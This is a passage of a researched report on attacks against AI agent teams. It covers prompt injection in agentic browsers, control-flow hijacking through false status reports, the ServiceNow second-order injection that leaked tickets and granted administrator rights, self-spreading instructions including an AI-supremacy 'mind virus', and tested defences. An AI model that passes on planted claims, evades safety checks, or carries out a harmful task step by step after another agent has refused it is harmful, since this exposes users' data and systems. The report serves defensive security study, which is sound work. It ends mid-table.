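The security firm Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion in January. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft on agentic browsers, which the firm did not name because their makers had declined to coordinate disclosure. The firm advised developers to extend the same-origin policy to the agents themselves.

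Roesner and Kohlbrenner end their paper by recommending that users avoid agentic browsers for now, but in their summary for the public they only urge caution. The products change quickly, so the table may no longer describe any of them exactly. Chrome's agent, for example, gained the ability to type into pages during the study.

### Leaks without planted text

Data can also cross between sites without an attack. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write a summary of the current page in a text box on that page. If the page embeds another site, the agent may include that site's content in the summary. The outer site then receives data it had no right to read, although the user never asked for the transfer.

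*AgentTell* (2026) examines a subtler leak, in which the agent's choices reveal a secret to a site. For example, browser agent 1 might learn from supplier B's account that the firm pays €190 for a chair, then visit supplier A and turn down every offer above that price. Supplier A could work out roughly what B charges without reading anything from B's site. The tests covered six models over 9,760 sessions, with no planted instructions and the same-origin policy intact. A model that never followed instructions on a web page could still leak secrets this way.

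### Why a web agent obeys when a chatbot refuses

An agent may also be less likely than a chatbot to refuse a harmful request from its own user. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (first published in February 2025), Chiang, Lee and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email. They tried each request three times with the model alone and three times with it running inside OpenHands, an open-source agent platform.

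The plain model refused all 30 times. The agent complied without any refusal in 14 of 30 runs, which is the source of the often-quoted 46.6%, and completed the harmful task in 10. The requests came from the user, so these figures don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds.

To find the cause, the researchers added the agent's components to the plain model one by one and counted outright refusals.

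| Set-up | Outright refusals |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 100% |
| With the user's goal in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| Also choosing actions one step at a time | 73.3% |
| Also seeing web pages and its own past actions | 53.3% |

The first cause Chiang and colleagues identify is that the system prompt contains the user's goal. A system prompt normally holds the developer's general guidelines, and they suspect that safety training prepares a model less well for harmful requests there. OpenHands also rephrased each request before passing it on, which sometimes made it sound milder. Without the rephrasing, outright refusals rose by 13.3 percentage points.

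The second cause is that the agent acts step by step. Filling in a recipient's address or typing a subject line looks harmless, so the agent may never consider the phishing email as a whole. The model refused more often, in 83.3% of runs, when it had to plan all its actions in advance.

The third is the growing record of pages and past actions. It gives the model much more text to sort through and lets it revise its approach by trial and error. Some agents refused at first and then carried on with the task.

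These explanations are plausible but rest on small numbers. Each set-up was run 30 times, so the first drop in the table is a difference of two runs and each of the others is a difference of six. On real websites instead of mock-ups, outright refusals fell to 10%, but the agent completed only about 3% of the harmful tasks, partly because it got lost in complicated pages. Better models will have removed some of that accidental protection.

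The problem persists in newer models. In September 2026 tests run without Anthropic's additional safeguards, the company's Claude Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser restrictions) refused 85.7% of 112 harmful computer tasks. The tasks differ from those of 2025, so the figures can't be compared directly. An agent team also recreates two of the conditions that Chiang and colleagues describe. The planner rephrases the user's request and divides it into steps, so browser agent 1 may receive only an instruction to fill in a form.

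### Injection rates in 2026

The success rate of prompt injections means little without knowing whether the attacker adapts to the model, how many attempts are counted, and which safeguards are on. Anthropic gives the fullest account. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported results separately for browsing, coding and other uses, which other developers' cards did not.

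Anthropic's browser test uses 110 web environments that the model never saw in training, with ten attempts in each. Professional attackers developed the injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models, so the attackers did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. A separate test of computer use, in which the model operates a graphical desktop, has 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The security firm Gray Swan optimised the test's automated attacker on those same scenarios.

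| Test and model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, Fable 5.1 without safeguards | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, Opus 5 without safeguards | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |
| Browser, Sonnet 5 without safeguards | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |
| Browser, all three with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1, optimised attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

Auto mode combines a check on incoming text with one that blocks dangerous actions. No attack worked in the 110 environments tested, which is impressive, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attacks worked in 2.7% of all such environments, a random sample of 110 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

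In the last row, only two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded, but they were in different scenarios, so with 200 attempts at each scenario the attacker succeeded in 14% of them. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is true of someone who targets a single firm, but a supplier who plants text on a popular page gets a new attempt each time another firm's agent visits, and none of those firms sees the other attempts.

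More attempts do not always help the attacker much. In the browser test, Fable 5.1's 29 failures were concentrated in ten environments. If every attempt had the same 2.64% chance of success in every environment, ten attempts per environment would have succeeded at least once in almost a quarter of them, instead of 9%. Some pages were far more dangerous to the model than others, and the average failure rate does not show which ones.

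The attack success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's effort. In coding tasks, Gray Swan's first automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without injection safeguards. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% against the same model. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on.

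For OpenAI and Google, the closest comparison is Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks from public competitions, which covers coding, tools and computer use but has no separate score for browsing. In July 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's September card, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. The rate for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8% after nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks were added. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its September model, as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't show how often attacks on it succeed.

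Models have become harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that an attacker with ten attempts had a 33.6% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan test. On the September benchmark, the figure for ten attempts against Fable 5.1 was 0.7%. The attacks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In July, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was too strong for the evidence. By September, reused attacks succeeded against the unprotected model in seven of 110 environments, though auto mode still stopped them all.

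A deployer also needs to know which model is reading the page. When Fable 5.1's filters detect possible cyber or biological danger, an older Claude model answers in its place. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly one in eight of these attempts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 did all the work itself. A firm that chose Fable 5.1 for browser agent 1 would therefore have to test the older models as well.

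## Taking over a team through one member: the Cornell Tech experiments and ServiceNow

The injection tests described so far measure whether a web page can get a single agent to carry out an attacker's goal. In a team, the agent that reads the page can unknowingly pass a false statement to a member with more power, which then takes the harmful action.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech got teams of agents to run an attacker's code by placing text on web pages and in files (*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, 2025). Eight months later, the security firm AppOmni reported a related weakness in Now Assist, the AI assistant of the business-software company ServiceNow.

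### The graph and the trace

Triedman and colleagues describe a team as a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can call on the second or send it a message. The graph shows everything the team could do. The action trace is the sequence of agent calls in a particular run, from the user's request to the final answer.

In the office team, arrows run in both directions between the planner and each of the other four members. A normal purchase might produce this trace:

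planner → browser agent 1 → planner → browser agent 2 → planner → document agent → planner → payment agent

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. Each time a report comes back, the planner's model chooses the next call, which can be written as

next call = π(q, h),

where q is the user's request, h is everything the planner has been told so far, and π is the planner's way of choosing. An attacker who controls only a supplier's website can't touch q or π. But browser agent 1 reads that website and reports to the planner, so the attacker can influence h, and a change in h can change every later call.

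Suppose the supplier's page contains text that looks like a technical notice about the state of the work. Browser agent 1 reports that it couldn't get the price because a file on the site has to be processed first. The claim is false, but the agent is doing its job by reporting what it found. The planner accepts this explanation for the unfinished task and sends the file to the document agent. The trace has now changed after the second call, and the document agent is handling a file that no one in the firm asked it to open. If the team also had a member that runs code, a similar report could lead the planner to send it the attacker's program.

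An ordinary prompt injection tries to get browser agent 1 to take the harmful action itself. It fails if the agent recognises the instruction or lacks the necessary tool. Control-flow hijacking avoids both problems because the agent only has to report what it read.

The hijacked trace also uses only arrows that were already in the graph. The planner is supposed to call the document agent, so a monitor that looks for messages between agents that shouldn't be communicating would find nothing. The planner made the call for the wrong reason, and the graph doesn't record why one agent calls another.

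The graph does show how much of the team an attacker can reach. With a planner in the middle, browser agent 1 is within two steps of every other member, so a page it reads could in principle trigger any action that any member can take. In a line where each agent only passes work forward, a page's influence can spread only to the agents after the one that reads it. That would protect a team that reads the web last, but most teams read first and act afterwards.

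### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a commercial computer system. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could tell it where to save debugging output. One customer gave it the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permission.

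In the Cornell Tech attack, the deputy is the agent that can run code. It has access to the user's computer, which the attacker lacks, and it uses that access when the orchestrator sends it a request. A permission check on the request would pass, since the orchestrator is allowed to make it.

The claim on the page seems more credible each time one agent passes it to another. The orchestrator receives a stranger's text as a teammate's report, and the code-running agent receives it as an instruction from the orchestrator, whose instructions it is built to follow. None of the three agents checks whether the claim is true. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) compares this to laundering, with agents acting as confused deputies that pass off malicious data as their own.

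The attacker also benefits because a browser agent usually summarises a page in its own words. A filter on incoming pages might catch suspicious wording, but a second filter between the browser agent and the planner would receive a summary without that wording, which would look like an ordinary progress report.

Hardy's compiler could be fixed fairly simply, by making customers prove their own right to any file they named. That works when a program can tell which part of a request came from whom. But in an agent team, a single sentence from the planner can combine the user's wish, the supplier's text and the browser agent's interpretation.

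### The experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested teams built with Microsoft's AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three software frameworks that handle the messages and turns in an agent team. In AutoGen they tried three ways of organising the work: the orchestrator from Magentic-One, a simpler scheme in which a model picks the next agent based on the conversation so far, and a fixed rotation. The agents ran on four models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers ran each variant of the attack ten times.

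In these tests, the user asked the team to do something harmless with a web page or a local file. An attack succeeded if the team ran the malicious code.

For comparison, the researchers also tested the teams with an ordinary prompt injection in the content. Separately, they asked for the harmful action directly, as a malicious user might, to see whether the agents would do it for anyone who asked. They conclude that hijacking works even on teams whose members resist both.

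Ordinary injection succeeded in about 0 to 1% of trials, averaged over the models. Hijacking through web pages succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the framework and scheme, according to the first version of the paper.

Some of these averages don't match the individual results. The web-page results for AutoGen's three schemes average 67%, 70% and 77%, but the paper prints 58%, 64% and 58%. It seems to have swapped the web-page averages with those for local files. The corrected range is 45% to 77%, so the mistake made the attack look weaker than it was.

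Figures for a single model avoid this problem. The paper's revised abstract reports that web-based attacks succeeded in 58 to 90% of trials with GPT-4o, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the attacker's code every time.

"Every time" means in all ten trials of a given variant. An attack that works three times in four will still succeed in all ten trials about once in eighteen series (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056), and seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 35% and 93%. Ten trials per variant are therefore too few to rank the frameworks, but chance can't explain the difference between 1% and 45% in averages over many trials.

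The size of that difference is harder to interpret, because the success rate of ordinary injection depends heavily on the attacker's effort, as Gray Swan's two automated attackers showed in coding tasks. A more determined attacker using ordinary injection would probably have succeeded more than 1% of the time here. The experiment shows that teams which resist one common form of injection can fall for a false report, but it doesn't establish that false reports are always fifty times as effective.

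AutoGen's results also suggest that a fixed turn order doesn't keep a team safe. Fixed rotation was one of the three schemes, and all three averaged at least 67%. In a rotation, the attacker can't choose who acts next, but the code-running agent still gets its turn and reads what the others have written, so the false report changes what it does.

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the reader passes the claim on, the orchestrator acts on it, and the code-running agent carries out the order. If each agent does so independently and with the same probability, a 67% success rate means that probability is about 87.5%, because 0.875^3 ≈ 0.67. Real runs have more steps and the steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the agents can't have been checking each other's claims very often.

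### Why a refusal does not stop the team

In some runs, an agent refused to perform a harmful action, but the team still performed it. Trail of Bits notes in its summary of the Cornell Tech results that the attack can also succeed when an agent explicitly recognises the text as unsafe. This finding should worry deployers most, because most safety training aims to make an individual model refuse.

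The refusal case in the paper's appendix comes from a run with an ordinary injection, so it is better evidence of how teams handle refusals in general than of how often hijacking gets past a refusal.

An agent's refusal limits its own actions but doesn't cancel the job, and the other agents learn of it only through a message. Because the orchestrator has been told to complete the user's task, it may treat the refusal like a broken link and try another approach. If Magentic-One's orchestrator restarts the team after repeated stalls, an agent that had recognised the danger loses its memory of having done so.

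One agent may also recognise the danger while a different agent has to stop it. The browser agent sees the whole page and can notice something odd, but the code-running agent may see only a short request from the orchestrator to run a program needed for the task. Chiang and colleagues found a similar problem in a single agent that carried out a harmful task one step at a time.

Even an agent that refuses most harmful requests is more likely to comply at least once if the orchestrator keeps asking. If it refuses a harmful step 90% of the time and the orchestrator finds three independent ways to ask, it refuses all three only 73% of the time (0.9^3 ≈ 0.73). Attempts on the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that refuses one request will tend to refuse a similar one. That helps the defender, but the orchestrator usually rewords the request or gives it to another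 agent.

Making every refusal stop the whole team would have blocked the harmful act in these runs if the refusal came in time, but models also refuse things by mistake. If the three readers in the office team wrongly object to 2% of the pages and files they open, and the errors are independent, about a third of jobs with twenty readings would stop unnecessarily (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). A rival supplier could also stop the firm's purchases by putting alarming text on a page. Stopping only the dangerous part and asking a person would disrupt less work, but someone has to decide in advance which parts are dangerous.

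Adding an agent that only looks for danger leaves a similar gap if the orchestrator treats its verdict like any other message. Trail of Bits warns that attackers can manipulate agents into giving false reports about security. If the orchestrator accepts "the supplier has passed its check" from any member, an attacker can try to produce that message without passing any check.

### A reproduction on Google's framework

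Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in July 2025 on Google's Agent Development Kit, which the Cornell Tech researchers had not tested. The team in its demonstration has an orchestrator, an agent that browses the web, and an agent that runs code. When the user asks for a summary of a page, the orchestrator sends the browsing agent to it, and the attacker's code ends up running on the user's machine.

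The one difference from the office example is that this attack bypasses the orchestrator. Google's kit gives agents a tool for transferring work to another agent, and in the demonstration the page's text leads the browsing agent to transfer the job directly to the code-running agent. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the orchestrator accepting a false report, and a designer who inspects only the orchestrator's decisions would miss this route.

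The firm published several other versions of the attack, and three of them show how hard it is to see where a hijacking began:

- In one, the browsing agent visits a page and saves what looks like a user preference to its memory. Nothing else happens. On a later visit to a different page, the saved preference leads it to pass code to the code-running agent. Someone who investigates the second page may not find the cause there.
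- Another gets around a security check that a language model performs on content from the web. The planted text is in the link, in the part of an address that normally points to a place on the page, and the check doesn't look there. Users copy such links from messages and documents without reading them to the end.
- A third uses a loop in the graph. The code-running agent can create web pages, and the browsing agent can open them, so the output of one hijacking becomes the input of the next. By the end, the browsing agent has a lasting preference for passing on any code it encounters.

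The firm built these demonstrations to show what is possible, and it doesn't report how often they fail. They confirm that the weakness also exists outside the frameworks the Cornell Tech researchers chose, but we can't infer from them whether 67% was typical in mid-2025 or is typical now.

Trail of Bits also stated in 2025 that more capable models showed higher attack rates. Results on Gray Swan's tests have improved since then, which suggests the opposite for ordinary injection. The injection rate in late 2026 is low, but it measures only whether an agent obeys planted text. An agent can refuse every instruction on a page and still report a false error message as fact. To find out how a current team behaves, a deployer would have to test the whole team and count the actions its most powerful members take.

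*Inter-Agent Computer Takeover*, an entry in the security vendor Promptfoo's collection of known weaknesses, offers some further evidence that agents are less cautious with each other than with people. It describes a test of 18 models, including GPT-4o and the slightly newer GPT-4.1 Mini, in which agents trusted requests from other agents and bypassed safeguards that work when a person makes the request. The attacker plants text in a document collection that one agent searches to answer questions. That agent then instructs a second agent, which has access to a terminal.

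### ServiceNow's Now Assist

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal work. They can add agents, such as one that sorts incoming tickets, to the software's Now Assist feature. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, studied what happens when such an agent reads a ticket that someone has tampered with.

When an agent in Now Assist can't complete a task alone, a feature called agent discovery looks for another that can, even if no one has connected the two in a workflow. A component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent, and a second component manages the flow of information and assigns the work. Together they do what this report calls an orchestrator's job. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know the two components exist.

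At the time of the report, discovery depended on three settings, and all of them allowed it by default:

- The language model had to support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both did.
- The agents had to belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents into a team when an administrator deployed them to the same chat assistant.
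- Each agent had to be discoverable. Publishing an agent made it so.

An administrator who published a few agents to one assistant had therefore built an agent team, possibly without noticing. The builders of the research systems at Cornell Tech, by contrast, knew they were making teams. Surveys may also undercount agent teams, because administrators can't report connections they don't know about.

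Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises incident tickets. The other can read, create and change records. He then created a user with very few rights, who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. From that account, he opened a ticket with an instruction planted in its description.

The attack took effect only when the administrator used the assistant on that ticket. The summarising agent read the description, and the system brought in the agent that could change records. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. The attacker could then open their own ticket and read the confidential text.

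AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection, because the planted text stays in a record until an agent acting for a more privileged user reads it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and he sent data out by email where the system allowed it.

### Whose permissions applied

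The attacker in Costello's test had no permission to read the confidential ticket, and ServiceNow's access rules would have blocked a direct attempt. But unless a customer configures them differently, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, who in this case was the administrator. The access rules correctly let the agents open the ticket because the administrator had permission to read it.

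This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the ticket in place of the file name. The system identified who had started the conversation but had no rule about who had written the text that the agents were acting on.

Press reports described the case a little differently. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, but in the main test both agents acted with the administrator's permissions. They differed in their tools, since one was built to summarise tickets and the other could change them. The summarising agent was nearly harmless on its own, so a company that reviewed its agents one by one might have judged it safe.

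One possible fix would be to let an agent do only what both the person making the request and the author of the text are allowed to do. The agents then couldn't have read the confidential ticket while working on the low-privileged user's text, because that user couldn't read it. But the rule would also interfere with honest work. An administrator who wants help with a junior employee's ticket may need the agent to look up records that the employee isn't allowed to see. No simple access rule removes the problem, because the administrator's work requires the same permission that the attack exploits.

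### ServiceNow's reply and the question of fault

Costello reported his findings to ServiceNow. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that the behavior was intended and updated the documentation to explain it. Costello agrees that it isn't a software fault in the usual sense. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), he called it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", which he found more alarming than a bug would have been.

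ServiceNow's position has some merit. Customers are paying for agents that help each other, and the product has controls for risky actions. The attack works only if the agents' tools run without human approval. In supervised mode, a person has to confirm each action, and AppOmni advises customers to use this mode for every tool that changes records or sends email. A separate setting, off by default, can override supervision, so that an agent with even one tool that runs without approval runs all its tools that way.

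So the defaults were less uniformly bad than the headlines suggested. ServiceNow's defaults connected the agents, but the customer's choice of tool settings also mattered. ServiceNow's position is weakest on the automatic grouping, because customers who haven't read the documentation may not know that their agents are connected, and they can hardly be expected to guard against cooperation they don't know is possible.

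Supervision would probably work better here than in the office team, where a fraudulent payment can look like the expected one. The administrator asked for help with one ticket, so a request to copy another ticket's contents into it would look strange. Supervision weakens when the administrator approves dozens of requests a day and stops reading them.

AppOmni's other main recommendation is to split the agents into separate teams, each with only the members its task needs, which removes arrows from the graph. A tampered ticket could still fool the summarising agent, but no other agent on its team would be able to change records. The firm notes that some risk remains, because an attacker can still misuse the abilities of the agents in the smaller team.

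AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November 2025, it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks prompt injections (AppOmni, 2025), and its report on the weakness recommends that product. The report also gives only AppOmni's account of ServiceNow's reply. But it describes the settings and the test in enough detail for a customer to check them, and its most useful advice, to supervise risky tools and separate the agents, doesn't require buying anything.

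### How the two cases differ

| | Cornell Tech | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| Who can plant the text | Anyone with a web page or file that the team reads | A user who can open a ticket |
| Member that reads it | One that opens web pages or files | An agent that summarises tickets |
| Member that does the harm | One that runs code | An agent that changes records |
| Authority it uses | Access to the user's computer or container | The administrator's permissions |
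| Result | The attacker's code runs | Confidential text leaks; in other tests, a user gains administrator rights |
| Evidence | Repeated trials with models of 2024 | Demonstrations on a commercial product, without a success rate |

The ServiceNow attack requires an account, which limits who can carry it out. That requirement is easy to meet in a large company, where almost every employee can open a ticket. Many companies also turn incoming email into tickets, which could let an outsider supply the text, though AppOmni's report doesn't describe testing this.

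The attackers also need different knowledge. A false report has to fit the team well enough for the orchestrator to act on it, and it fails if no member can run code. With agent discovery, the attacker doesn't need to know which agents exist. The planted text can describe what should happen, and the system searches for a member that can do it, just as it does for an honest user.

The text in the ServiceNow ticket was closer to an ordinary prompt injection than to the false reports in the Cornell Tech experiments, because it openly told the agent what to do. A model better at ignoring instructions in a ticket would have blocked Costello's attack at the first step, but that ability helps less against a false report, which contains no obvious instruction.

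ServiceNow's customers can separate agents that don't need to work together. The weakness is hard to remove from the orchestrators that the Cornell Tech researchers attacked, because an orchestrator's purpose is to choose the next agent based on the reports it receives. Developers have tried checking whether each call still serves the user's original request, but in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) got past such checks even when advanced models ran them.

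## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

In the Cornell Tech attack, a false report leads one powerful agent to run the attacker's code, and the attack ends there. A spreading instruction also gets each agent that accepts it to pass it on. Suppose browser agent 1 reads a supplier's page containing an instruction to recommend a certain chair and to repeat the instruction in every report. The planner reads the agent's report, accepts the instruction and copies it into its next message to the document agent, which saves it in the shared folder. The supplier planted the text only once, but it reached an agent that never opened the page.

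Agents pass the instruction to one another in their normal output. This helps an attacker most when the agents that read the web have few permissions, because the instruction can spread until it reaches an agent that has more. Once the instruction is in the shared folder, it can also survive a restart of browser agent 1.

### Two demonstrations from 2024

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted an instruction in content that one agent on a team would read. The instruction told the agent to do its part of the attack and to copy the instruction into its output, where the next agent would read it. The attack worked even when the agents didn't share all their messages. Lee and Tiwari proposed tagging each message from another agent, and reported that the tags greatly reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards.

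Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated a much larger population in *Agent Smith*, with up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads images as well as text. The agents chatted in random pairs, and each kept an album of images as its memory. The researchers put a specially altered image into one agent's album. When an agent used the image in a chat, its partner stored it too, and soon almost all the agents held the image and gave harmful answers.

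Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that in attacks like the one in that simulation, the memory system does the copying, because it stores incoming text and images verbatim. No agent had to be persuaded to copy anything. An office team that summarises what it reads is harder to infect this way.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For agents, it is

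R = c × p,

where c is the number of peers that a compromised agent messages, and p is the chance that the message takes over the agent that reads it. With five peers and p = 0.3, R is 1.5. The first agent compromises 1.5 others on average, those compromise 2.25 more, and the fifth round adds about 7.6.

If p is 0.15, R is 0.75 and each round is smaller than the last. The expected total, including the first agent, is

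1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents.

A defence can therefore stop an epidemic without making any agent immune. If each agent interacts with five peers, the defence only has to push p below 0.2. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold in terms of the number of peers, writing that an instruction tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others.

Even when R is above 1, an outbreak can die out by chance. In the first example, the first agent has a 17% chance of compromising none of its five peers (0.7^5). The probability q that the whole outbreak dies out satisfies q = (0.7 + 0.3q)^5, which gives about 32%. A deployer who plants one test instruction and sees nothing happen could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that the team is safe.

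Gu and colleagues also allowed for recovery, which happens when an agent no longer has the image in its memory. Let β be the chance that an infected agent passes the image on in a chat it starts, and γ the chance that it recovers in any round. It stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and starts a chat in half of them, so R = β/(2γ). The spread dies out if β is no more than 2γ, but the researchers left open how to build a practical defence that achieves this.

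### Why a small team doesn't fit the model

The formula assumes an endless supply of fresh peers, and each member of the office team has at most four. It also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. Browser agent 1 messages only the planner, so with p = 0.3 it compromises 0.3 agents on average. If it succeeds, the planner can pass the instruction to the three remaining members and compromise 0.9 of them. The expected total is

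1 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.57 agents.

If the instruction starts with the planner, the total is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. A single value of R for the whole team would hide this difference.

*Corrupting Ties* (2026) reports a larger gap for planted biases, which include no instruction to copy them. The network had one central agent and four outer ones, the same shape as the office team. A bias planted in the centre changed the outer agents' decisions by about 27% on the study's measure of divergence. Planting it in one, two or three outer agents barely changed the centre's final decision. The effect on the rest of the network rose only when all four outer agents carried the bias, and then to about 13.5%.

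A central agent can weigh one biased opinion against three unbiased ones, but the office planner often has no other reports to compare, because only browser agent 1 sees the prices behind the firm's logins. The Cornell Tech results also show that orchestrators readily act on a single false report about the state of the work. The study is therefore somewhat reassuring about teams that vote on an answer, but less so about teams whose agents each handle a different part of a purchase.

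Shared memory causes a different problem, because a note has no fixed number of readers. Suppose a planted note in the shared folder has a 15% chance of taking over a member each time that member reads it. With messages to five peers, 15% was low enough for the outbreak to fade. But if the document agent reads the note once in each of ten jobs, its chance of falling for it at least once is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. (This treats the readings as independent.)

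Jing and colleagues conclude that a compromise is also much harder to roll back in a team with shared memory and many connections than in a single agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that an operator would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the remaining ones could reinfect the team.

### Vaccines in a simulated laboratory

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested defences on a team with a more realistic division of labour. Their simulated chemistry laboratory has seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and a robot engineer called Deng. The agents ran on five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

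Each simulation began with a harmless research task. After the team had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of five agents, chosen at random. They left out Atlas because of its authority, and Deng because it would probably obey without passing the instruction on. The attack succeeded if an agent told the laboratory's robot to mix chemicals that explode.

In one run, the first agent presented the order to a colleague as urgent work for a client. The colleague told Atlas that it was switching to the new job, Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng ran the code. Each agent put the order in its own words, so a filter that looked for the original text would miss it.

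The researchers compared four defences, each given to every agent in the team:

- The passive safety instruction told agents in their system prompt to beware of suspicious messages.
- The active safety instruction also told them to work against the spread of such messages.
- The passive vaccine was a false memory at the start of the agent's history, in which it had received a malicious request and refused it.
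- In the active vaccine's false memory, the agent had also warned its colleagues.

None of them mentioned explosions. One vaccine, for example, involved a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the defences made agents less willing to follow harmless instructions. In 5,400 trials, they gave unusual but harmless instructions to agents with a realistic history of seven messages, and GPT-4o judged whether the agents complied. The explosion counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the 36 simulations for each pairing of model and defence.

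| Defence | Explosions in 180 simulations | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 23 | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 22 | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 18 | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine did best, but it beat the two instructions by four or five simulations out of 180, which could be chance. The difference in cooperation is much too large to be chance. Suppose an odd but legitimate request, such as twelve chairs in twelve colours, needs the consent of three agents who decide independently. It would get through 66% of the time without a defence (0.871^3), 67% with the active vaccine, and only 14% with the passive instruction (0.523^3).

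On average, the instructions reduced cooperation but the vaccines did not, although the paper's abstract says that the defences in general tend to reduce it. The vaccines' effect, however, depended heavily on the model. The passive vaccine prevented every explosion with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini blew up the laboratory in half of its simulations with or without the vaccine. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety instructions increased the number of explosions from 5 without a defence to 10 with the passive version and 12 with the active one. A firm that changes the model behind its agents would have to test its defences again.

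Explosions are also an imperfect measure of spread, because an instruction could reach most of the team and still count as a failed attack if no agent operated the robot. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o grade the agents' behavior on a scale from actively resisting the instruction to actively spreading it. Both types of defence reduced the number of compromised messages, by up to 2.8 with GPT-4 Turbo and the passive instruction.

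Peigné and colleagues tested simple attacks and only one kind of sabotage, and they acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for working well together. Their percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024. Testing a defence on normal work as well as on attacks is still useful, because a team of agents that refused everything would prevent every explosion but get no work done.

### Breeding instructions against newer models

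Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the same question with models from late 2025 and early 2026. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if an agent that adopts it then passes it to others. To find effective ones, they had a language model write many versions, tested how well each spread, and had the model revise the best over several generations.

The first setting was a team of six agents on a coding project. One agent started out with an idea and could only send messages. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more successfully. Haiku agents started writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email.

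The first agent did much of the spreading itself. When the researchers let it message only one teammate, which then had to pass the idea on, the idea usually didn't reach the others.

The second setting tested longer chains. Two agents met, had ten turns each, and then lost their conversation, so an instruction could survive only in the files they kept. The researchers tried four instructions, ranging from leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting files from a user's home directory. The first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings. What happened next depended on where the partner had saved the instruction:

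| Where the infected agent kept the instruction | Success at the next meeting | Contacts needed for exponential spread (1/p) |
|---|---|---|
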